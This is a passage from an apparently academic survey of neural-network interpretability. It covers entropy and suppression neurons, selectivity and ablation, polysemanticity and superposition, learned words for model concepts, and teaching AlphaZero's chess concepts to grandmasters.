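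These results are good evidence that suppression is common in the two convolutional networks, but they don't show that people could name what suppresses each neuron. Under the formal definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers its activation at all, so almost any neuron with a negative weight will qualify. The size of the drop is more informative. Hesse and colleagues show channels with a recognisable pattern, such as one that matters for border collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed. They find such pairs of related classes repeatedly, but describe this part of the analysis as qualitative.

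An experiment on skin lesions shows why the absence of a concept can matter. The researchers trained a classifier on images in which every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. A standard correction penalised the classifier for using the patch as evidence for "benign". When the researchers then put patches on the malignant lesions instead, the corrected classifier recognised only 17% of them, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as evidence of cancer. Penalising that use as well raised the figure to 43%, so it weakened the shortcut but didn't remove it.

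### Neurons whose role shows in the output

A label can correctly describe a neuron's inputs without describing its effect on the output. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that fire almost exclusively on one to five tokens, usually variants of one word. One of them, which could be labeled "school", fires on "school", "Schools" and "schooling". It makes "girl", "boy" and "district" more likely as the next word and "school" less likely. Over 80% of these neurons make the tokens that trigger them less likely to come next. They seem to help remove information about the current word so that the model can predict the next one.

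Other neurons have no such label but clearly affect the output. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which affect how confident a language model is in its next word. They work through the last steps of the computation, which start from a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small) that summarises the text so far. A normalisation step centres this list and divides it by its standard deviation. A matrix then converts the result into one score for each of about 50,000 tokens, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities.

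About a dozen of the 768 directions in which the list can vary have very little effect on that matrix's output. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions, so they don't raise any particular token's score, but they increase the spread of the list. The normalisation step then divides the whole list by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores together. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving both scores changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, so the same token is still more likely, but by a smaller margin.

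Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and measuring the change in the model's error. They then repeated the measurement while holding the divisor in the normalisation step constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it substantially changed the effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of it. They found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

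Entropy neurons still respond to patterns in the input. One of them becomes more active when a passage repeats itself, which is usually when the model is very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation during repeated passages, the uncertainty of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. So the neuron lowers the model's confidence, which makes predictions slightly worse when the model is right and much better when it is confidently wrong. "This passage has occurred before" is a concept of a kind, but someone looking for a shared topic in a set of short snippets would probably miss it.

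Cases like these are a reason to describe neurons by their effects as well as their inputs. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) developed two methods for describing neurons by their effects and compared them with the common method of describing the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. They judged separately how well each description fitted the inputs and the effect on the output. Combinations of all three methods did best on both measures. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones. However, a list of the words a neuron promotes would still fail to describe an entropy neuron, because it promotes no particular words.

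### Whether neurons without a concept matter

A dead neuron does nothing useful, at least on data like the probe dataset, because removing it changes nothing. Most of the evidence suggests that active neurons are useful even when they match no concept.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each neuron was for one of the classes that an image classifier must tell apart:

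selectivity = (average activation for the best class − average for all other classes) ÷ (sum of the two averages)

A neuron with an average of 3 for its best class and 1 for the others has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers then set neurons to zero one at a time (ablation) and measured the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. Dead neurons can't explain it, because they have a selectivity of zero and do no damage when removed, which would push the correlation the other way.

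But a class is only one kind of concept. A neuron that detects wheels helps with many classes, so it gets a low selectivity score. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test selectivity for features like this. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) came closer, because it also used each neuron's best IoU with a human concept. In a network trained on scenes, removing neurons that matched concepts poorly tended to lower overall accuracy more than removing neurons that matched them well. This is the most direct evidence against treating unlabelled neurons as unimportant.

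Zhou and colleagues were mainly defending the importance of selective neurons. Removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. For more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one class. These drops are partly due to picking the worst-hit class, since the largest of 365 changes will look substantial even if removing a neuron changes predictions at random. The damage may also be fairly weakly related to selectivity. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a neuron's selectivity and the damage to its worst-hit class, and many highly selective neurons were unimportant for every class.

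Ablation can also mislead when several neurons carry the same information, because removing one does little harm even if the information is essential. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues removed several neurons together and got results suggesting that selectivity was mildly beneficial. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) avoided ablation by rewarding or penalising selectivity during training. In one network, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, a twentyfold reduction lowered accuracy by only about two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. They also checked whether selectivity in the first two networks had moved from single neurons to combinations of neurons, and found that it had fallen in the combinations too.

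A later study of a larger network, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), complicates this. It found that selectivity in ResNet-50 rose sharply in the first pass through the training data, then declined in the early and middle layers. Suppressing selectivity from the start made the finished network worse, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. The study suggests that many selective neurons in a finished network are left over from early training. Removing the most selective neurons from the finished network did less harm than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more harm in the last group of layers. Much work on labelling neurons, including that of Dalal and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues, concentrates on layers near the output, where neurons that match a concept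 are most likely to be important to the network.

Even there, it would be risky to dismiss the unlabelled neurons as unimportant. When Ji and colleagues removed a ResNet-50 neuron labelled as responding to cats' eyes, accuracy fell mainly for kinds of cat. They report no such test for the neurons that their ratio excludes, which they suspect are redundant. The size of a neuron's weights might be a better first check than its selectivity. Zhou and colleagues found that it was the only property associated with a larger loss of overall accuracy when a neuron was removed, and Stolfo and colleagues also picked out entropy neurons for investigation because their weights were unusually large.

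## Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts

A neuron can be active, selective and useful to the network and still get a poor label, because the inputs that activate it have nothing obvious in common. In a well-known example from Olah and colleagues (2017), a neuron in an image network responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. No single concept in a candidate set can fit such a neuron well. If half the patches that activate it show animal faces and the other half show car bodies, neither label can have a precision above 0.5. IoU can't exceed precision, so it is also at most 0.5 for either label.

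Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, who described "multifaceted" neurons that respond to many types of features. The 2022 paper uses "polysemantic" only for neurons whose features are unrelated. Neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity.

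### Polysemantic, distributed, superposed

Explanations of these neurons often use two other terms, distributed representation and superposition, which are easy to confuse with polysemanticity. Both are easiest to explain with directions. A layer of m neurons outputs m numbers for each input, which we can treat as a point in an m-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. The linear representation hypothesis, a common assumption, is that each feature has a direction in this space. When a feature is present, it moves the point along its direction, and the effects of several features add up.

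In a distributed representation, a pattern across many neurons represents a concept. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a single decoder can recover each feature's value to a chosen accuracy. Without this condition, any set of overlapping directions would count as superposition.

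Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "dog" and "car". If each feature's direction lies along one neuron's axis, each neuron responds to one concept. If both directions are rotated by 45°, a dog produces the activations (0.71, 0.71) and a car produces (−0.71, 0.71), so the second neuron is equally active for both. That neuron is polysemantic, and each concept is distributed over both neurons. But there is no superposition, because the directions are still at right angles and rotating them back restores the original representation exactly.

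A representation can also be distributed without any polysemantic neurons. If a layer has one neuron for dogs, one for cats and one for horses, each neuron has a clear label, but the layer represents "animal" only through all three together.

Superposition is possible without a distributed representation. A single neuron can represent two features if dogs raise its value to 1 and cars lower it to −1. A layer of such neurons has more features than dimensions, but each feature depends on only one neuron.

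### The argument for superposition

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons goes as follows:

1. There are more useful features than neurons.
2. Each feature is rare, meaning that most inputs don't have it.
3. A network can tolerate some interference, in which the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of another.
4. So training makes features share neurons, because representing more features is worth the interference.

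In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks to test whether training would do this. Each input was a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise lay between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into fewer numbers and was trained to reconstruct the original from them, with a ReLU at the end. The loss gave more weight to errors on important features.

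With five features and only two dimensions, the network kept more features when they were rarer. When all of them were common, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, storing the features in each pair in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions.

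An approximate formula for the loss of the version without the ReLU helps to explain the difference:

loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction, with a length near 1 if the network represents the feature fully and 0 if it doesn't represent it at all. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows with every overlap between two directions. Without a ReLU, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is present, because the ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero.

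Two features that share a neuron interfere less often when they are rare. Suppose dogs raise a neuron's value, cars lower it, and each appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Applying a ReLU to the neuron's value recovers dogs, and applying it to the negated value recovers cars. This fails only when both appear and cancel out, which happens on 1 input in 10,000. If the neuron represented only dogs, the network would miss a car on 1 input in 100. Shi and colleagues find that, in general, representing both features gives a smaller total error than representing only one whenever each feature is present in fewer than half of the inputs.

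### Objections to the premises

Researchers can't easily test whether useful features outnumber neurons, because they don't agree on what counts as a feature. The toy experiments can't settle the question, since the experimenters chose the number of features. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Even if useful features do outnumber neurons, a network might leave most of them out. If there were a million useful properties, a layer of 5,000 neurons could represent only the 3,000 that help most with its task, just as the toy network left out the less useful features when features were common.

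Most positions in an image don't show a dog's head, and most words aren't part of a clause about music, which supports the premise that features are rare. But rarity depends on how we define the features. Every text has a language, so "language of the text" is always present, while "written in French" is rare.

Some rare features, such as fur, ears and eyes, tend to occur together, so they would interfere with each other far more often than independent features would. The toy networks used directions at right angles for features that occur together, where possible, and opposite directions for features that never do. The argument therefore still holds, but co-occurrence affects which features share neurons. If real networks do the same, a polysemantic neuron will tend to combine concepts that rarely appear in the same input, which may partly explain why its concepts look so unrelated.

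How much interference is tolerable depends on how later layers read the features. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which suggests that a layer could store many more features than it has neurons. But a linear readout of the dog-and-car neuron recovers at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues report that, in theoretical models, a layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number of features active at once if a single linear map is to recover every combination of them. With a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation, the width only has to grow roughly in proportion to that number. A neuron in the next layer can't run such a search, because it only computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed function. Networks also have to compute new features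 from the stored ones, and for some families of tasks this provably takes more width than storing the results. Estimates of how many features a layer could store therefore overstate how many it can use.

Even if all the premises hold, we can't infer superposition from a polysemantic neuron. The 45° rotation produces such a neuron with only two features in two dimensions.

### Three features in two neurons

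The smallest example of superposition with more than one neuron also shows why the number of polysemantic neurons is a poor measure of it. Let features A, B and C have directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. When A is present with a value of 1, neuron 1 is at cos 60° = 0.5 and neuron 2 at sin 60° = 0.87. B gives −1 and 0, and C gives 0.5 and −0.87. (As in the toy networks, these neurons can be negative, because the ReLU comes only at the readout.)

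Neuron 1 responds at 0.5 to both A and C, so its strongest activations would come from both. Neuron 2's strongest activations would all come from A.

To read back a feature, the network multiplies each of the two activations by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only A is present, the sum is 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. The ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so the readout is exact. If A and C are both present at full strength, the neurons are at 1 and 0, and the readout identifies the right two features but at half their strength. If all three features are equally strong, their contributions cancel out and both neurons are at zero. No decoder could distinguish this input from an empty one, as Shi and colleagues point out.

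Rotating all three directions together keeps the angles between them the same. The layer therefore represents the same features with the same interference, but individual neurons respond to those features differently.

| Directions of A, B, C | Neuron 1 for A, B, C | Neuron 2 for A, B, C | Neuron with a positive response to two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°, 180°, 300° | 0.50, −1.00, 0.50 | 0.87, 0, −0.87 | Neuron 1 |
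| 30°, 150°, 270° | 0.87, −0.87, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, −1.00 | Neuron 2 |
| 90°, 210°, 330° | 0, −0.87, 0.87 | 1.00, −0.50, −0.50 | Neither |

With the directions at 90°, 210° and 330°, both neurons would look like clean detectors, one for C and one for A, even though the layer still represents three features in two dimensions. B makes neither neuron positive, so someone who labelled the neurons by their strongest activations would miss that the layer represents B.

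### How much space each feature gets

Some features in the toy networks got a dimension to themselves, some shared one and some got nothing. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain this with a quantity they call capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. In the triangle above, each feature has a capacity of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, and the triangle's three capacities add up to exactly 2, the maximum for two dimensions.

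A network therefore has a fixed amount of capacity to divide among features. At the best allocation, all features that share dimensions would benefit equally from a little more capacity. A feature gets a full dimension if, even when it already has nearly all of one, more capacity would help it more than it would help the features that share. A feature gets no capacity if even the first bit would help it less than it would help those features.

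Two equally important features should split a dimension evenly if returns diminish, meaning that the first half of the dimension reduces the loss more than the second half does. If returns increase instead, one feature should get the whole dimension and the other nothing. In the models that Scherlis and colleagues studied, rare features had diminishing returns and common features had increasing returns.

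They found an exact solution for a network that squares its neurons' values and has to output a weighted sum of squared features. It depends on each feature's weight v in that sum, and on the features' kurtosis k, which is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. For a feature that is either zero or one fixed size (positive or negative with equal probability), k is 1 divided by the share of inputs on which it is present. For a bell curve, k is 3. If λ is the benefit threshold at which the budget is used up, then for k above 3:

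- A feature gets a full dimension if v is above λ.
- It gets nothing if v is below 2λ ÷ (k − 1).
- In between, it gets a share of a dimension.

For example, a network might have two neurons to represent four features, with weights of 2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Each feature is present on one input in eleven, so k is 11, and the threshold λ is 1. The most important feature gets a full dimension, the two middle features get half a dimension each, and the last gets none because its weight is below 0.2. If k were 3 or less, one of the middle features would get the whole second dimension and the other would get none.

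Scherlis and colleagues conclude that networks tend to represent the most important features with neurons that each respond to one feature, and less important features with polysemantic neurons. Their capacity formula doesn't quite establish this, because capacity stays the same when all the feature directions rotate together. A feature with a capacity of 1 has a direction to itself, but that direction may involve several neurons.

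If the account is right, each feature in a polysemantic neuron matters fairly little on its own, but the neuron can still matter a lot because it represents several features. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their finding that neurons which match concepts poorly tend to matter more for overall accuracy.

### Polysemantic neurons where there is room for every feature

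Superposition occurs when a layer has fewer neurons than features, but a neuron can also become polysemantic in a layer with enough neurons for every feature. The 45° rotation shows one way this can happen. If nothing in the network pushes features to align with individual neurons, they can lie along any direction, and most directions involve several neurons.

Features are more likely to align with the axes in some layers than in others. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in its design, such as the activation function, encourages this alignment. Word embeddings, and the numbers that one transformer layer passes to the next, don't have a privileged basis.

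*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, match concepts better than arbitrary directions in its activation space do. The researchers applied a random rotation to the activations of the fifth convolutional layer and searched for concept detectors among the rotated directions. They found 80% fewer distinct concepts than among the original neurons, and partial rotations had smaller effects. If the neurons had been arbitrary directions, the rotation would have made no difference. So at least some features in this network align with neurons, and a lack of alignment can't fully explain why other neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

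Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). A network's weights are random before training, so each feature happens to have one neuron that represents it slightly better than the others do. Training can widen this difference until only that neuron represents the feature. If the same neuron starts out best for two unrelated features, training may leave it representing both. Lecomte and colleagues show, in theory and in experiments, that this can happen even when the network has ample neurons for all the features, and that possible causes include regularisation (a penalty added during training) and noise in the neurons.

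With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, we would expect roughly 50 such collisions at the start of training, because there are 499,500 pairs of features and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting out with the same best neuron. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 500,000 neurons. Not all of these collisions would last through training. If both features increase the neuron's activation, later layers can't distinguish them, so training favors separating them. If one increases it and the other decreases it, the collision can persist, because a ReLU readout can distinguish the two features, as with dogs and cars, provided that they rarely occur together.

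Incidental polysemanticity complicates the definition of a feature as something that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, because extra neurons make collisions rarer but not impossible. Retraining a network from new random weights could help show whether its collisions happen by chance, since chance collisions should involve different features each time. In the toy models, which features shared a dimension depended strongly on which ones occurred together in the data, so the same combinations should tend to recur.

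### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers have no list of a real network's features, so the evidence from real networks is less direct. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a feature is present from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the best single neuron for a feature. If accuracy rises considerably as k increases, the information is spread over several neurons.

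In the early layers, many neurons fired on large collections of unrelated word sequences. The models represented compounds such as "social security" by combining a few of these neurons, which can work because their collections differ. If one neuron fires on "social security" and fifty other phrases, and another fires on "social security" and fifty different ones, the two fire together only on "social security". In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single broad feature, such as whether the text is Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but while some features gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, others split into finer features, and many stayed the same.

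Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the first quarter of the layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. They rely partly on a pattern in the weights, large values combined with negative biases, that the toy networks use to store features in superposition. The estimate therefore assumes that the toy networks are a good guide to real ones, though their inventors thought it very unclear whether they are. The evidence that some neurons in the middle layers respond to only one feature is also tentative, since the researchers say their methods can't prove this.

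Evidence for distributed representations is stronger, at least in AlexNet, an old image network. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared its neurons with its principal components in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, chosen so that the first captures as much as possible of the variation in a layer's activations, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variation, while it took 2,782 single neurons to account for the same share.

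By definition, no other set of directions at right angles can score higher on this measure than principal components, so their higher score was expected. The size of the gap is more informative because it shows that the neurons in this layer vary together in a fairly small number of patterns. Dey and colleagues also removed directions step by step, starting with those that varied most. In most layers, removing principal components lowered accuracy faster than removing neurons, so the network seems to depend on these patterns. This comparison also favors principal components, because removing each of the first ones removes more of the variation than removing a neuron does.

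A user study with 22 participants tested whether people could make sense of the patterns. For each neuron or component, the researchers showed a series of images ordered from low to high values, next to the same images in random order. Participants had to pick the series that changed coherently. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, and the difference was clearest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. Participants didn't have to name what changed across the images, so the study can't show that principal components match concepts more often than neurons do.

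The AlexNet results also provide little evidence about superposition. A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, and the components are always at right angles. Principal components may therefore undo something like the 45° rotation, but they can't separate more features than the layer has neurons. To do that, researchers usually use sparse autoencoders, which can learn many more directions than there are neurons.

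### When two concepts count as unrelated

Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on which concepts we regard as related. A neuron that fires on wheels and coins looks polysemantic unless we consider the concept "round object". Gurnee and colleagues face the same difficulty with their probes. If a neuron fires on nearly every input with a feature but also on many without it, it may be polysemantic, or it may represent a more general feature than the one they tested.

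Under looser definitions, almost any neuron counts as polysemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In the language model GPT-2, these top groups overlapped by more than 60% between positive and negative film reviews from the IMDB dataset. But two random selections of 30% of the neurons would share 30% of their members by chance. Both classes also consist of film reviews, so a neuron that responds only to talk of actors would be in both groups.

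In language models, a neuron may seem to respond to unrelated concepts because they share a word. For example, a neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may only be responding to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as a confound in measures of superposition and notes that earlier work had not checked whether the inputs that activate an apparently polysemantic neuron share a word form.

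A wide enough concept, such as "thing", can always cover every input that activates a neuron, but it is a good label only if the neuron also responds to the concept's other members. Suppose a neuron is active on 50 of 60 patches with wheels, 50 of 60 with coins, and nothing else. "Wheel" alone has an IoU of 50 ÷ 110 = 0.45. If the probe dataset contains 130 patches with round objects, "round object" scores 100 ÷ 130 = 0.77. If it contains 1,000 such patches, including plates, clocks and buttons that leave the neuron inactive, the score falls to 0.10. The label "wheel or coin" scores 0.83 in both cases, and some methods allow such formulas.

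This test can rule out a proposed wider concept, but it can't show that no wider concept exists. In the case with 1,000 round objects, the neuron might be responding to metal discs with a raised rim, and a researcher who never thought of that would mistakenly call the neuron polysemantic.

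## Patterns for which people have no word

A neuron that responds to metal discs with a raised rim tracks a single pattern, even though that pattern has no short name. Anyone who has handled coins would recognise such a disc. Concepts don't need names. For example, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites single hippocampal neurons in marmosets (small monkeys) that respond to both the face and the voice of the same individual.

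When a pattern has no name, people may recognise it at once and need only a phrase to describe it, they may learn to recognise it from examples, or they may be unable to perceive it however many examples they see. A neuron that responds to any of these patterns would score badly against a list of common words, and a longer list helps only if someone can put the pattern into writing.

### Easy to recognise, awkward to name

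Zhang and colleagues looked for SAE features that correspond to the first letter of a token. No single feature matched a letter exactly. When a feature activated on every token with the right first letter but also on some others, they compared it with simple rules, such as "the letter is among the first two letters" and "contains the letter". They conclude that the SAE had learned something close to "the letter near the start".

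A person can apply that rule immediately, although English has no word for it. Someone who tested the unit only against "starts with S" would record it as a flawed detector of a familiar concept, when it may be a good detector of a slightly unfamiliar one. Even the better rule is approximate, because the unit's boundary also depended on the token's language.

### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for machines' concepts. They assume that some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and that even those that seem shared probably differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that correlated fairly well with the sentiment of a text. Calling it a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it tracks what they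 mean by sentiment, while a new label reminds them that it may not.

A good new word is also neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. People can also combine words, as in "houseboat", more easily than they can combine paragraphs of explanation.

One objection to coining new words is that people can already describe anything they understand. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but reply that long descriptions make communication slow and hard to build on. This makes new words a convenience rather than a necessity, which is a much weaker claim than their title makes. They also accept that people can use a new word for a concept before they understand it. This is a problem for neuron labelling, because anyone can define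 a word as "whatever activates this neuron" and get a perfect IoU, but people learn nothing from the word unless they can apply it to new inputs.

The paper includes small experiments with Gemma, a language model from Google. The researchers added a word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. One new word stood for answers that Gemma rates as good. They sampled several answers to each question, had Gemma score them, and trained the word on the best and worst. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. An example of the first was effusive, and an example of the second was a refusal. The difference in ratings is modest, and ordinary English is enough to describe what the researchers learned, which is that Gemma rates effusive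 answers higher than refusals.

### Training a model on new words

In a larger study from October 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a newer Gemma model on words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. Each word had 2,100 training examples. On average, using the word in a prompt closed 92% of the gap between the model's default answers and the examples.

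The researchers then asked the model what each new word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. Long descriptions, which a second model compiled from the answers to twelve questions, closed 83% of the gap. So existing English did almost as well as the new words, but people already have names for these seven concepts.

Single-word synonyms did much worse, closing 39% of the gap even when the researchers counted only the best one for each concept. The researchers call some of these words machine-only synonyms, because people see no relation between the word and the concept, but both have the same effect on the model. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

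These synonyms may be less alien than they look. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should be short. Many of the synonyms also resemble the existing word whose embedding the researchers used as a starting point, so they may reflect that word as much as the concept. The word for short text started from "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

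One concept in the study has no everyday name. It is an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given a trained word for the concept, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The comparison is uneven because the word was trained on far more examples. The word may also work mostly by making answers short, since the trained word for "short" produced probable answers even more often, 72% of the time. But it probably has another effect too, because adding it to a request for answers with numbers raised the share of probable answers from 10% to 24% without making more answers short.

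### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

The best evidence that people can learn nameless patterns comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters. They use "concept" broadly, for any unit of knowledge that helps with a task. Each concept was a direction in a layer's activations, so the results are only indirect evidence about single neurons.

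They found the directions as follows:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred after its search, and some worse sequences that it had considered.
3. They looked for a direction v with v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the layer's activations along the preferred and the worse sequence. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) Of all the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours directions that involve few neurons.

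Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they collected more positions that fitted its direction. They chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students learned considerably more from positions chosen for a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

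A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from the network's activations on human games and on AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This filter removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both.

The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts.

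| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage. Players know each of these ideas, but the combination was new to the grandmaster. His score on puzzles for this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but say this description may be incomplete.

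The scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The paper gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept is treated as one observation, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be significant, though by a much smaller margin.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers compared the student networks with networks trained on random positions, but they taught no grandmasters that way. The players may have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, surprising moves. Schut and colleagues consider this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can learn something from examples without a label, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular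 concepts.

### Patterns people cannot see

Even an expert may be unable to recognize some patterns. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these errors to non-robust features, patterns in the data that predict the class well but that tiny changes can disrupt.

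"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that altered each image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", so the dataset would look full of mistakes to a person. But a new network trained on it learned to classify ordinary images. Because the classes were chosen at random, what people could see in the pictures did not predict the labels, so the new network must have learned from the alterations.

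Ilyas and colleagues infer from the brittleness of these features that people can't understand them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions that inference and hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a person could name what such a feature normally responds to, even though the alteration that triggers it looks like noise.

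Two other replies question how much these features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard. If non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use features of the data at all, and calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. So an image that looks like noise to people may or may not contain a pattern they can't see.

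### Whether networks arrive at human concepts anyway

The opposing view is that well-trained systems tend to learn abstractions that people also use, because those abstractions describe the world well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the related idea that different networks converge on similar representations as one of the field's four core hypotheses. But networks could converge on representations that don't match human concepts. For instance, the word "lack" shortened the answers of two models, although both come from Google and may have had similar training.

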